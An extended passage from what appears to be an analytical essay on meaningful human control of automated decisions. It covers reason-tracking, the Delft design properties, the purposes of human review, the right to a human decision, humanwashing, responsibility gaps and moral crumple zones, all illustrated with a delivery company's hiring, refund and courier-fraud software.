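Kozlovski's main objection would remain even if everybody agreed on which reasons count. A system that tracks reasons has to turn them into an output, and proponents have said little about what should happen when the reasons, once weighed, do not favour any one option. The philosopher Joseph Raz gives the example of a person choosing between a career in law and a career as a clarinettist. Neither career is better, but they are not exactly equal either. If they were, a slightly higher salary in law would settle the matter, and for most people it wouldn't.

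Recruiters often have to choose between applicants with different strengths. Suppose one applicant has ten years of experience, and another speaks four languages and learns fast. A recruiter could reasonably interview either. If a model scores them 0.71 and 0.70 and the cut-off falls between the two, the system automatically rejects the second. The gap depends on how the model weighs experience against languages, which came from the training data or a designer's choice, though it can look like a fact about the applicants. Kozlovski doubts that a correct weighting always exists.

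The problem affects tracing too. Suppose the recruiter asks why the software preferred the first applicant and is told "experience". That is a reason to choose her, but it doesn't explain why her experience outweighed the other applicant's different strengths. In Kozlovski's comic version, a meal planner recommends a banana because it is creamy but cannot explain why creaminess should count for more than a pear's sweetness. Anyone who has to answer for the decision needs to know the trade-off. A recruiter who can see that both options are reasonable may also stop challenging the software, and so lose some ownership of the decision.

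Kozlovski outlines some possible solutions but leaves them to future research. Software could detect hard cases and pass them to a person. Designers could build in a way to resolve them, such as a more precise definition of "best applicant", or what the philosopher Ruth Chang calls a commitment, in which a person puts themselves behind one option and so creates a reason for it. Theorists could also look for a version of meaningful human control that relies less on reasons. Passing hard cases to a recruiter is the obvious choice for the delivery company, but if they are common, the recruiter may end up reading most of the 400 applications.

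The objection is weaker than it first appears, because human recruiters facing the same two applicants have no access to a hidden right answer either. A defender of tracking could require only that the software never choose an option the reasons rule out, and that a person has knowingly chosen how to break the tie when the reasons leave several options open. The invoice model fails even this weaker requirement, since a supplier's use of a scanner is no reason to withhold money that the company owes. Hiring is a harder case because the company may be able to defend its tie-break, but it cannot tell the applicant with 0.70 that the other one was better.

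### From conditions to design

Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues (2021), in *Meaningful human control*, report a more practical complaint from engineers, that the concept is ill-defined, ignores the context in which systems operate and offers no concrete design guidelines. The complaint has merit. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's account gives developers no specification they can build to, because which people matter, which of their reasons matter and how responsive the system must be all depend on the context.

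Giulio Mecacci and Santoni de Sio made this idea more definite by ordering reasons according to their distance from what the system does. A proximal reason is narrow and close in time, such as a driver's intention to brake now. A distal reason is broader and more remote, such as a plan to get home safely, a company policy or a law. Kozlovski describes the simple rule they suggest for a self-driving car, which is to act on the most proximal reason that does not conflict with a more distal one. In their example, a driver called Lucy wants to steer for herself, and the car lets her. When she fails to slow down for an obstruction, the car takes over because her wish to steer now conflicts with her plan to arrive safely.

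At the delivery company, a clerk's click is a proximal reason to pay an invoice. The finance director may have a more distal rule that nobody pays into a new bank account before phoning the supplier. Software that ranked the director's rule above the clerk's click would hold the payment until somebody had made the call. A developer can specify who may give which instructions and which instruction takes priority when they conflict.

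The ordering also explains what went wrong with the diary agent that Baum and colleagues imagined, which turned away mostly students. It tracked the proximal reasons for each refusal but not a distal one, the research leader's commitment to mentoring.

Kozlovski objects that giving each reason a "proximity value" assumes a common unit of measurement that may not exist. This seems only partly fair. The scale ranks reasons by how closely they bear on the system's behaviour, and a ranking needs no unit. How much a reason matters depends on the rule that designers add to the ranking, and Mecacci and Santoni de Sio accept that reasonable people will disagree about which reasons a system should follow. But the objection holds when two of the company's policies conflict and are equally remote from any single payment, such as paying small suppliers quickly and checking every invoice thoroughly, because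 the ranking does not determine which should take priority.

Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues, a group of engineers, designers and philosophers at Delft that includes Veluwenkamp, propose four properties that a system should be designed to have. One of their test cases is a hiring system that scores video interviews by facial expression, choice of words and tone of voice. Its makers trained it on the interviews and annual appraisals of the employer's current staff. The employer sets a pass mark, and neither the employer nor the candidates receive any explanation of the scores.

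The system should have an explicit domain of use, with moral limits as well as technical ones. Car makers already specify the roads and weather in which a car may drive itself. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues would also specify what a system should not do even if it can, just as a hammer is meant for driving nails although it can injure people. In hiring, this means writing down the reasons that matter to the employer and the candidates, and addressing the conflicts between them. For example, the employer may want to reduce discrimination, while candidates may want a say in how they present themselves. The employer may conclude that it should not use AI for hiring at all.

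People and software should also represent the task and each other's limits in compatible ways. In hiring, an employer may take "competence" to mean the ability to calm an angry customer, while the model has learned to score a steady voice highly. The head of finance had a similar mismatch with her invoice model, and asking what the model responds to could have exposed it.

Responsibility should not exceed a person's power to act on it. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues take from earlier work on human–machine systems the requirement that

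responsibility ≤ authority ≤ ability.

A manager who has the final say over hiring but simply signs the software's list has authority without the ability to use it. An employer who sees the assessments only after the selection has finished also lacks that ability, whatever the contract says about final decisions.

Finally, there should be explicit links between what the software does and the decisions of people who are aware of their responsibility. Anyone who makes a morally significant choice, such as where to put the pass mark, should know at the time that they are responsible for it. An investigator should also be able to start from any outcome and readily find the human decisions behind it, so the company has to log its choices about design, use and policy. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues acknowledge that this requirement may be stricter than the original tracing condition, under which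 a responsible person might exist without anyone being able to find them. With such a log, an investigator could trace the supplier's unpaid invoice back to whoever decided to train the model on that archive.

These properties answer much, but not all, of the complaint about abstraction. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues say that a system completely lacking any one of the four is not under meaningful human control, but that a system with all four may still fall short. Each property comes in degrees, and the researchers give no general measure of how much is enough. They also concede that the properties do not translate directly into design guidelines. Still, a company can check a particular product against the properties, which it could hardly do with the tracking condition alone.

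Some researchers now try to measure control in practice. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) describes interviews with 103 users of Tesla's driver-assistance features about tracking and tracing. It adapts the method for software teams, who might ask colleagues when they believe an agent needs human approval. It also notes that there is no strong evidence yet for its advice to assign responsibility only where control exists. *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* (2026) combines questionnaires about how much control drivers feel they have with measurements of their behaviour. A company would need both kinds of evidence, because the head of finance would have said in an interview that she was in control.

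## What human control is for

How much human control a company needs over its hiring software, and where to put it, depends on what the control is supposed to achieve. The company can check the software against all four of the Delft group's properties and still not know either. People who call for human control seldom state its purpose, and they may have any of five in mind: safety and precision, responsibility and accountability, morality and dignity, democratic engagement and consent, or the stability of institutions. A person whose place in the process suits one of these purposes may be useless for another.

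### Five purposes

| Purpose | What control it calls for, and where | The rejected applicant | The refused refund |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety and precision | Whatever arrangement makes the fewest harmful mistakes in tests, even if it includes nobody | A recruiter rereads applications near the cut-off, if that reduces mistakes | A team leader samples last week's refusals and corrects the rule |
| Responsibility and accountability | A clear link between each choice and a person, at any stage, and a record of the reasons | The head of recruitment answers for the cut-off | A manager answers for the refund policy |
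| Morality and dignity | A person who makes the final decision about the individual | A recruiter reads the application before rejecting it | A clerk reads the complaint, if 30 euros raises a question of dignity at all |
| Democratic engagement and consent | Affected people who understand the system well enough to accept or challenge it | Applicants learn what the model scores and can dispute it | Customers see the rules before ordering and can contest a refusal |
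| Institutional stability | A visible person whose presence makes others trust the institution | A recruiter's name appears under the rejection | A human voice answers the telephone |

If precision is the aim, a company has no reason to prefer people just because they are people. People improve precision when they are better at the task than software, when the context matters and is hard to model, or when circumstances change without warning. If the couriers' location data fail for an afternoon, a clerk who has heard about the failure will stop trusting the data, while the refund software may keep using them to refuse claims.

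The purposes also differ in what the person needs to know. To prevent mistakes, a clerk may only need a list of situations where the software tends to fail. An applicant who wants to dispute a score needs to know what produced that score. An explanation tool could supply that information and so provide some accountability. But it can't take the blame for a bad decision, so a person is still needed to take responsibility.

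### When the purposes conflict

Suppose the company tests its hiring software on 400 old applications and compares the results with the verdicts of an expert panel. The software alone makes 32 mistakes. When a recruiter reviews and overrides some of its decisions, the two together make 44. If accuracy is all that matters, the company should drop the recruiter's review, but if applicants have a claim to a human decision, it may have to keep the review despite the 12 extra mistakes. Most of the harm from those mistakes would fall on good applicants who would have got an interview from the software alone, rather than on the company.

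*A Right to a Human Decision* (Huq, 2020) gives the example of Flint, Michigan, which had a highly effective machine-learning tool for finding defective water pipes. In 2018 the city gave in to pressure from residents and went back to human decisions, which found defective pipes at a far lower rate. Residents got the change they wanted in how the city chose where to dig, but some of them presumably waited longer for a safe pipe.

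Consent can also reduce precision even when no human reviews the decisions. Applicants who know exactly what a model scores can challenge a mistake, but they can also tailor their applications to the model.

### The argument for a human decision

If the software is more accurate, the case for keeping the recruiter has to rest on something other than accuracy. The usual candidate is the thought that people are entitled to have certain decisions about them made by another person. Shany (2023) even assesses it as a possible new human right. Spelled out, the argument has four premises:

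1. Some decisions affect people so seriously that whoever makes them owes each person a judgement of their own case.
2. Judging someone's own case means staying open to facts that nobody listed beforehand, instead of inferring the answer from other people who look similar.
3. The person also has an interest in being heard by somebody who can understand an objection and change the outcome because of it.
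4. Only a human can judge and listen in this way.

It would follow that the company owes the applicant a human decision, even if software would make fewer mistakes overall.

The second premise describes what Binns (2022), in *Human Judgment in algorithmic loops*, calls individual justice, the idea that each case should be assessed on its own merits, without comparison to earlier ones. Binns argues that only human judgement can meaningfully serve it. The idea goes back to Aristotle, who thought that for some matters of human behaviour, no general statement can be right. Consistency, by contrast, requires treating like cases alike. A fixed model is normally very consistent, since two applicants with the same recorded features get the same score. It falls short on individual justice for the same reason, since it ignores every unrecorded difference between them.

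Huq rejects the conclusion. He writes mainly about governments, though he counts hiring among the decisions that machine learning could feasibly take over. Since people design and train every model, he thinks a right to a human decision only makes sense as a right to human judgement after the software has classified someone. He finds no justification for such a right that holds in general.

### Does the company owe the applicant a judgement of her own case?

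A government needs a justification for imprisoning people or cutting off their benefits, but a grocery company that turns down an applicant withholds a job she had no right to. Even governments often act without giving reasons. Huq points out that judges dismiss objections without explanation, as the US Supreme Court does when it declines to hear cases, and he thinks that requiring full reasons every time would overwhelm the state.

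Still, rejection can deprive someone of a livelihood, and it does more damage if many employers buy the same model, because a candidate who scores badly with one employer then scores badly with the others. So the premise has some force in hiring, though more for the last two candidates than for all 400 at the first sift, and very little for a 30-euro refund.

### Can anyone avoid generalising?

A recruiter who prefers an applicant with ten years' experience is relying on how other experienced people turned out. Huq argues that judgement in general works this way. He adds that software can use evidence about the individual, and a human can rely on statistics.

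People do seem to mind, though. In *'It's Reducing a Human Being to a Percentage'* (2018), an earlier study by Binns and others, a participant called one woman the victim of a system that must "generalise based on, like, somebody else". Participants who saw several styles of explanation found decisions less just when the explanation cited a similar earlier case than when it described what would have changed the result. Another participant agreed that a man deserved his outcome given the model's assessment of him, but wasn't sure that he "actually deserved" it.

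Huq takes a better version of the complaint from recent philosophy. A laptop shows a blue screen nine-tenths of the time. Its owner, who is out, believes that it is blue now. A friend walks past and sees that it is. Both beliefs are reasonable, but only the friend's would have been different if the screen had been another colour. This is close to Nozick's test. Huq accepts that statistical evidence like the owner's is good enough for predictions. It is more troubling as a basis for blaming people for past acts, partly because it cannot deter. Customers gain nothing by being honest if the company will refuse them whatever they do.

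This reverses the usual order of importance of the two examples. The hiring model predicts how well an applicant would do the job, so relying on statistics is easier to defend. The refund software decides whether a bag of groceries arrived last Tuesday. If it refuses a refund because customers with four earlier claims are usually lying, it puts the company in the position of the laptop's owner, and an honest customer has a real grievance about the 30 euros. To settle it, someone needs to check better evidence, the photograph of her doorstep, but software might be able to do that too.

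The rest of the second premise is harder to dismiss. Suppose the applicant has a two-year gap in her employment because she was nursing her father. *Better together?* (Corrêa, Garsia and Elbi, 2025) defends human oversight partly as a way of bringing empathy to such cases. In its example, an employee misses deadlines after a bereavement. A manager might allow more time, while software that applies a fixed measure would record poor performance. Huq answers that if a model lacks a relevant fact, the company should add it for everyone, because correcting cases one at a time leaves a deficient system in place. That works for common circumstances such as employment gaps, but less well for circumstances nobody has thought of yet. Where the company applies a closed rule, such as a legal requirement to hold a work permit, Huq is right that listening to the applicant would make no difference.

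There is also some doubt about how far human judges tailor their decisions to the individual case. *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* (2026), by researchers at Duke and Sungkyunkwan universities, describes machine-learning models of individual magistrate judges, trained on court data to find out what drove each judge's decisions. In some cases judges differed so much that similar defendants received unequal treatment. Some of those differences may reflect attention to the particular case, but a defendant assigned the stricter judge cannot tell whether they do.

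### What it takes to be heard

An Arkansas woman, Catherine Taylor, could not get housing assistance because an automated background check had flagged her by mistake. No one found the error until "one conscientious human being," in the words of the data scientist Cathy O'Neil, looked into it. Huq takes this case seriously but thinks it is misleading because it draws attention to one person and away from the mistakes that a system of human review would add.

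Suppose 40 rejected applicants write to the company, and ten of them were wrongly rejected. A recruiter reinstates eight of those ten, but also nine of the other 30 because they argue well, which corrects eight mistakes and makes nine new ones. Wrongly rejected applicants who never wrote stay rejected, and Huq expects that wealth, education and class will affect who writes. He also cites the American federal courts, where judges gained more freedom to depart from sentencing guidelines in 2005. Differences between judges' sentences then grew sharply, nearly doubling in some places.

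These figures bear on the argument about accuracy, but the third premise is that being heard matters whatever the result. Huq suspects that this is little more than an aesthetic preference, which our children may not share. He also doubts that human attention is always dignified. A stranger may rank people in a hurry or dislike them. Users of a therapy chatbot have reported that it is easier to talk to because they "don't feel judged". An applicant with a stammer or an old conviction might well prefer a form to an interview.

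That is a good reason not to make everyone deal with a human. It is a weaker reason to deny one to an applicant who wants to object and finds nobody to object to. She may accept the risk that the recruiter will dislike her, as people generally do when they ask for a hearing.

A hearing also requires more than a person's presence. AUSPUBLAW's *Reason Giving Without Reasoners* (2025) discusses a plan in Nevada to have AI draft rulings on disputed unemployment benefits, based on hearing transcripts and documents. A human referee would review each draft, and the aim was to cut the work from three hours to five minutes. Referees who agreed with a draft would sign it. Those who disagreed would revise it, which would take longer and lead the agency to investigate the discrepancy. Referees could therefore change a claimant's outcome, but they would have a strong incentive not to.

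### Is it something only a human can do?

When Huq wrote in 2020, it was natural to think of software as a formula applied to a fixed list of features. Language models can now read a covering letter and process an explanation nobody anticipated, and the Nevada plan assumes they can. The fourth premise therefore needs a firmer basis than the ability to process unusual facts.

Solove and Matsumi (2024) argue that machines decide in a fundamentally different way from humans, and that decisions about people involve moral and emotional considerations that algorithms are not ready to handle and perhaps never will be. Relying on what can be counted may also change the decision itself. For example, when a model replaces a recruiter, the question changes from whether an applicant would be a good colleague to whether she resembles people whom managers rated highly.

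Huq accepts that machine decisions are inappropriate when a choice has an ethical component, or when nobody has a sound measure of the thing to predict, which is a bigger concession than his conclusion suggests. One of his examples is evaluating teachers, whose contribution is hard to define. "Good employee" seems no easier to define than "good teacher", which makes his inclusion of hiring look optimistic. Zimmermann and Lee-Stronach argue that where past injustice has shaped the circumstances people come from, algorithms alone cannot distinguish with enough nuance which cases are relevantly similar. For example, if managers used to mark down women who returned from maternity leave, the model will treat two equally able applicants as different.

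But these are reasons to distrust a particular kind of software, and a human who relied on the same past appraisals would deserve no more trust. Another defence of the premise concerns who is judging. According to a review on Jotwell of the article *Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment*, the rule of law requires that anyone who dispenses justice could also be subject to the laws they apply. A recruiter has been turned down for jobs and may be again, whereas software never will be. This partly explains why a rejection by a person can feel different. The argument is weaker when applied to companies, because its force comes from democracy and a grocery company is not a democracy.

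Huq's tentative alternative is a right to a "well-calibrated machine decision", one that does not rely on flawed training data and meets common industry standards. The Regulatory Review's *A Right to a Better Decision* describes his proposal more broadly, as a claim to better decisions by either humans or machines. This right would give the applicant a ground for challenging the model itself, which a human glance at her file would not. It would also help people who never complain. But it would not help her if the model is generally sound but gets her case wrong.

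The four premises make a better case for human review of objections than for a human decision on every application, which they do not show to be necessary. The reviewer would need time and authority to reconsider when an applicant says that the software missed something about her. Huq opposes even this kind of review, and his point about who complains is the one a company should worry about most. Binns likewise warns that uneven use of human judgement can create its own injustice. Levesque (2024) calls the exemption that elites enjoy "analog privilege". One example is content moderation, where a select few get human review. If the delivery company's recruiter reads only the objections that come through a friend of the manager, only applicants with connections get individual justice. How to build a fairer appeal route is a practical problem, and the answer depends on the stakes.

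### Control for the sake of appearance

The fifth purpose requires only that people see a human and feel reassured. In *Strange Loops*, Brennan-Marquez, Levy and Susser (2019) distinguish between whether a human has real influence over a case and whether one appears to. When a human appears to decide but doesn't, they call it "skeuomorphic humanity", after design features that imitate an older technology, such as the shutter click on a phone camera. Their example is a clerk at a vehicle registration office who says the insurance card has to be on paper, with no exceptions. The customer sees a person and may try pleading, but the clerk has no authority to bend the rule.

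Appearances can be worth protecting. American judges must withdraw from a case if they merely appear partial, to protect public confidence in the courts. Many people think that a patient should hear a terminal diagnosis from a human in the room, regardless of who or what made it. A company that runs self-driving cars might keep a backup driver who adds nothing to safety, so that pedestrians feel at ease.

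None of these has to deceive anyone. The judge's withdrawal doesn't conceal a biased court, and the doctor who breaks the news need not pretend to have read the scan. An email that reads "Anna has carefully considered your application" is a lie if Anna never opened it. "Kind regards, Anna" is less clearly a lie, but it invites the same false belief. An applicant who believes it may write Anna a long letter about her father's illness when she could have challenged the cut-off or asked what data the model used. Brennan-Marquez and colleagues identify this loss of a real chance to contest the decision as one of the harms. Another falls on the public, which can hardly debate whether software should reject job applicants if it believes people still do it.

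The delivery company can ask whether applicants would still feel reassured if they knew the truth. Google faced a similar question in 2018, when it demonstrated a telephone assistant that hesitated and said "mm-hmm" like a person. After critics objected, Google said that the assistant would identify itself. The delivery company could tell applicants that software assessed the application and that Anna is passing on the result, and say whether she can change it. Some applicants would still be glad of a human name. If the company expects them to lose that comfort once they know what Anna does, it is relying on deception. It also risks losing the trust it meant to protect, since applicants may find out.

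If human control over an automated hiring decision is only an illusion, an applicant may lose a chance at a job. Defenders of illusory control can point to harmless examples, such as lift buttons that have no effect but give impatient passengers something to press, but those buttons don't change when the passengers arrive.

### Humanwashing

Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026), in *Humanwashing*, name this practice after "greenwashing". The term means language about human involvement that presents a system as favourably as possible without disclosing its drawbacks, and they mainly criticise the phrase "human in the loop". Remote-controlled machinery has a real loop, because sensors send information to an operator and the operator's commands travel back to the same machine. A system that rejects job applicants has no such return path, so they think the phrase describes nothing in that system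 but suggests that it is safe.

They recommend asking whether the human takes part in training the system or in its decisions. If the human takes part in decisions, the next questions are what effect the human has and what evidence there is for it. A human with no evident effect is probably humanwashing. The delivery company could show an effect for the 20 applicants its recruiter sees. The recruiter has no effect on the outcome for the other 380, so a general claim that hiring has a "human in the loop" would mislead them.

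The test should be amended so that the evidence matches the purpose of the control. A recruiter might listen properly to every objection in a month and find that each rejection was right. The applicants would have had their hearing, even though the outcomes would have been the same without the recruiter. A company that promises fewer mistakes should therefore count mistakes, and one that promises a hearing should show how long the recruiter spent and what they could have changed.

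Wilson and colleagues also draw on a chapter by the philosopher Linda Eggert in *Responsible Use of AI in Military Systems*. Eggert criticises the usual idea of meaningful human control on grounds of compliance, dignity and responsibility. Eggert writes about weapons, but Wilson and colleagues recognise the same problems in health care, finance and aviation. They are easy to find in hiring too. A recruiter in full control can still discriminate, so control does not secure compliance with the law. A recruiter who rejects applicants after six seconds shows them no more respect than the software did. And it isn't fair to blame recruiters for a model somebody else chose just because they signed off on the decision.

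The best reply is to accept these problems but deny that they defeat the notion of meaningful human control. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven never claimed that control was enough to make a system acceptable, and the company can change something in response to each problem. It can measure whether the recruiter reduces unlawful rejections, give the recruiter time to read, and assign the choice of model to a manager who will answer for it. But this reply makes human control a means to several separate ends, so the company has to show that the person serves each of them. If the person serves none, the reply gives the company no reason to keep that person in the process.

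## Who is responsible when a person signs off

Companies often keep a reviewer in an automated process so that somebody will answer for its mistakes. Suppose every suspension at the delivery company needs a junior fraud analyst's approval, and she approves the suspension of an honest courier whose phone kept losing its signal among tall buildings. He loses a week's wages. The analyst's name is on the decision, but it isn't obvious that she or anyone else is to blame.

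### The argument that nobody is responsible

*The responsibility gap* (Matthias, 2004) starts with how people usually divide responsibility for a machine. Someone who burns down their house with a candle is at fault, unless the candle exploded, in which case the manufacturer is. Makers tell users what a machine will do, often in a manual, and users who switch it on accept responsibility for the results. This arrangement breaks down when a machine keeps learning after delivery, because nobody can say beforehand what it will do. Matthias imagines a lift that adapts to the traffic in an office tower and leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, so he misses an important meeting. The manufacturer could not have predicted this, and nobody in the building told the lift to do it.

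The argument runs as follows:

1. A person is responsible for an outcome only if they knew the relevant facts and were able to choose differently in the light of them.
2. Learning systems produce some outcomes that neither their makers nor their users could predict or control.
3. Nobody other than the makers and users could be responsible for those outcomes.
4. Therefore, nobody is responsible for them.

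Matthias largely assumes that there are no other candidates for responsibility. He thinks giving up such machines is unrealistic, and concludes that we must find moral and legal ways to deal with the gap.

Responsibility may require less specific knowledge than Matthias assumes. An operations manager who sets the suspension threshold at 0.9 cannot know which couriers are honest, but if the scores are accurate, she knows that up to one in ten of those she suspends will be. Matthias argues that such statistics do not help to settle who is responsible, because even if 97 per cent of lifts run close to their best performance, that is no guarantee against errors. Yet someone who knows that a policy will wrong some people needs a justification for it, whether or not she can name them. *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* (Santoni de Sio and Mecacci, 2021) takes a similar view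 of a car company's manager who knowingly puts an unpredictable vehicle on the road.

Makers and users also control more than the second premise suggests. Matthias argues that useful systems have to learn while they operate, and that learning by trial and error makes mistakes unavoidable. That may be true of lifts, but a company can keep a fraud model fixed between updates and test each update on old cases. Even if nobody can inspect the model's reasoning, managers choose whether to use it, for which decisions, and above what score to act. Matthias replies that society cannot do without such systems. This is more convincing for planetary exploration, one of his examples, than for locking a courier's account before anyone has phoned the courier.

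Responsibility might also lie with any regulator that permitted the system or, according to some philosophers, with the company itself. David Copp argues that if every member of an organisation has an excuse and yet somebody must be to blame, the organisation must be a moral agent. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks (2024), in *Artificial agents*, also tend to regard companies as moral agents, but they doubt his argument. Wanting to blame an organisation would not make it a moral agent if it responded only to its own interests and never to moral reasons.

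Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller accept that nobody may be culpable for some harms, but deny that this is a problem. Bridges sometimes collapse even though everyone took reasonable precautions, and society tolerates this. They would tolerate it for AI too, provided that the technology reduces the overall risk, minimises the risk to each person, and fails as rarely as is technically feasible. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* likewise argues that such a gap in responsibility is not necessarily a problem.

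Santoni de Sio and Mecacci agree that some gaps are acceptable, but reply that people still disagree about what reasonable care means for AI. They also object to letting engineers decide what it means. In medical negligence cases, courts have moved away from relying only on doctors' opinions of other doctors, partly because a profession may judge in its own interest. Similarly, the vendor's data scientists may sincerely believe that one wrongful suspension in ten is the best anyone can do, but that doesn't settle whether couriers should have to accept that rate.

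### Four gaps in the courier's case

Matthias was mainly concerned with culpability, which is blame for wrongdoing. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci distinguish it from three other kinds of responsibility that can also be missing.

A culpability gap can arise even without machine learning. Large organisations have long had what political theorists call the problem of many hands, in which many people each contribute a little to a harm. The vendor treated location data as reliable, the company's engineers never tried the model in a district of tower blocks, and the analyst approved a case that looked like all the others. Each may have a fair excuse. But people who expect to have an excuse have less incentive to take care, and a victim who finds nobody to blame may settle for a scapegoat.

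Moral accountability means being able to answer when somebody asks why. The courier rings the analyst, who can tell him only that his score was 0.93. She doesn't know what produced the score, and the vendor may be keeping the details secret to protect its product. Nobody wants to be culpable, but Santoni de Sio and Mecacci think people should want to be accountable in this sense, since explaining oneself is part of living with others. A manager could accept all the blame for the suspension and still not be accountable if she could not tell the courier what had triggered the alarm.

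Public accountability is the duty of public bodies to explain their conduct to a forum that can question them, pass judgement and impose consequences. Software can weaken it by moving discretion from officials who meet citizens to programmers and contractors whose work is harder to scrutinise. A grocery company has no such duty in the strict sense. A labour inspectorate does, and it could not fulfil that duty if it used a contractor's model to decide which complaints to investigate and could not explain why it had dropped the courier's. The nearest equivalent within the company would be a works council that asks how many honest couriers lost their accounts last year and learns that only the vendor has the figures.

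Active responsibility is the duty to prevent harm. A gap arises when people do not recognise this duty, or lack the ability or motivation to fulfil it, so the gap exists before the company suspends any courier. A developer at the vendor may believe that protecting honest couriers is the customer's job. A manager at the delivery company may know that phones lose their signal among tall buildings, but launch the model anyway because her bonus depends on the date.

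A remedy for one gap may do little for the others. Software that explained each score would help the analyst answer the courier, but an explanation that arrives after the suspension can't help anyone prevent it. A mandatory sign-off seems to close the culpability gap because it always identifies a person who approved the decision.

### The nearest human takes the blame

Matthias considered a similar remedy, in which a human expert verifies every result and takes responsibility for it. He called this the "trivial solution" and rejected it, because if an expert were available for every machine, nobody would need the machine. A company can still use the machine if it chooses a reviewer who is not an expert and gives her very little time, but she probably can't verify every result.

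Suppose the analyst has half an hour each morning to review 100 flagged couriers, or 18 seconds each. Comparing a location trace with the doorstep photographs takes about five minutes, so checking all 100 would take more than eight hours. She therefore glances at each summary and approves every suspension. If ten of the couriers are honest, all ten lose their accounts, as they would have without her, but the company's records now show that she approved each suspension. If nobody had signed off, a complaint would have led to the model, the threshold and the people who chose them. Now the company can attribute the suspension to human error, send the analyst on a training course and change nothing else. A court may recognise that her approval was a formality, but the people running a disciplinary meeting may still blame her.

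*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) named this pattern after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. A moral crumple zone is a person who takes the blame when a complex system fails, despite having had little control over it. The arrangement protects the technology at the expense of the nearest human, and it can arise even if the company didn't intend it.

One of Elish's examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A valve jammed open, and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level in the reactor, so the operators inferred it from another tank, which stayed full. They thought there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps, and over a third of the reactor core melted. Within two weeks, a *Los Angeles Times* headline read "Nuclear Accident Blamed Primarily on Human Error". Elish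 accepts that the operators made the accident worse. But they acted on wrong information, in a control room that others had designed, and the plant's managers had let a recurring blockage go unrepaired for weeks.

In 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona. According to JOLT Digest, Uber reached a civil settlement with the victim's family, while the safety driver was charged with negligent homicide. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci think some moral blame also falls on Uber, which chose to test unsafe features on public roads, and on the state authorities, who allowed this in order to attract technology companies.

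JOLT Digest describes another problem for social workers who use predictive software. People blame them for ignoring the data if they override the software and a tragedy follows, and for enforcing a bias if they follow it and it discriminates. The fraud analyst is in much the same position, except that one mistake is easier to defend. If she suspends an honest courier, she can at least point to the score of 0.93, but if she clears one who turns out to be cheating, she is on record as having ignored it. Holding her responsible may therefore make her more likely to approve suspensions.

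People's intuitions about blame may add to the problem. *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-Human teams* (2026) reports four studies, with 1,801 participants, about morally serious mistakes by two-member teams in which it was unclear who was responsible. Participants assigned more responsibility to a human whose partner was an AI than to one whose partner was another human, even when they imagined themselves in the human's place. The researchers suggest this is because people see AI as more constrained, and so as a less plausible moral agent.

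By contrast, Rogelberg (2026), in *Adding AI ’employees’ is backfiring by creating new office scapegoats*, reports research in which workers were more likely to blame AI "employees" for workplace mistakes. The two findings may be compatible, because treating software as an employee could make it seem more like someone who can be at fault. Blaming the software would spare both the analyst and the manager who gave her 18 seconds.

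### A gap in control

The philosophers Frank Hindriks and Herman Veluwenkamp argue in *The risks of autonomous machines* (2023) that there are no responsibility gaps, meaning cases in which blame is fitting but there is nobody to blame. In their view, either a harm was an accident that nobody deserves blame for, or somebody deserves blame indirectly because of how they designed, built or regulated the system. In their 2024 paper, they add that the idea of a responsibility gap is incoherent, because if blame is fitting, there is a reason to assign it, and nobody can have a reason to do something impossible.

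This is a little hasty, since it depends on a strict definition of the gap. Suppose the courier lost his wages because of five small oversights, none of which deserves more than a mild rebuke. He may feel that the total blame falls short of the harm, whether or not that shortfall meets the definition. *What responsibility gaps are and what they should be* (Veluwenkamp, 2025) revises the concept, replacing it with two narrower ones, "epistemic responsibility gaps" and "control misalignments".

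They also make a proposal that is more useful to a company: a system has a control gap if the control it exercises falls short of the moral control it ought to have, or at least imitate. In practice, such a system exposes people to more risk than is morally acceptable. A drunk driver has a control gap from the moment he sets off, even if he gets home without hitting anyone. If the fraud model cannot recognise faulty location data, it may have a control gap as soon as the company switches it on.

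Veluwenkamp and Hindriks hold that the people who design, manage and regulate a system have a duty to close such gaps. If their failure to do so stops the operators from doing their jobs properly, the operators have an excuse. In one of their examples, a machine injures a factory worker because the safety officers and facility managers left out crucial safety measures. The officers and managers are to blame, not the staff who were running the machine. By the same reasoning, whoever gave the analyst 18 seconds per case is indirectly to blame for the wrongful suspensions, and the analyst is probably not to blame.

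The company would then have to decide, before launch, how much risk of wrongful suspension it may impose on honest couriers. Making fewer mistakes than a human analyst might not be enough. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks think the acceptable risk may be lower for machines than for people, whose flaws are part of the human condition.

The paper describes four ways to close a control gap. The first is to turn the software into a moral agent, which a grocery company can hardly buy from a vendor, but the company could use the other three. It could give the analyst the location traces and five minutes per case, so that she has meaningful control. It could add safety barriers, such as having the model ignore deliveries where the signal jumps about, or paying suspended couriers until somebody has checked the evidence. Or it could change the conditions in which the model operates, for instance by agreeing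 with the works council that nobody loses an account without a telephone call first. An 18-second sign-off does not close the gap, because it does not reduce the risk to couriers.

### Paying is different from being at fault

Liability is a legal duty to pay for a harm or face some other penalty, whereas blameworthiness depends on what a person did, knew and could have done. Matthias mostly treats moral and legal responsibility together, which makes the responsibility gap he describes look more alarming than it needs to. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven point out that some forms of legal liability, such as strict liability, require only fairly simple causal control. Criminal responsibility usually requires knowledge, intention, capacity and opportunity as well.

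A company can therefore owe compensation even if none of its employees is at fault. If the software locks out a courier who earns 90 euros a day and he misses five days, he loses 450 euros. A legal system can require the company to compensate him because it ran the software, without deciding whether anyone was careless. Whether he can claim the money depends on the country and his contract. But the company does not need a reviewer just to give him someone to sue, and he would do better to sue the company, if he can, than a junior analyst who works there.

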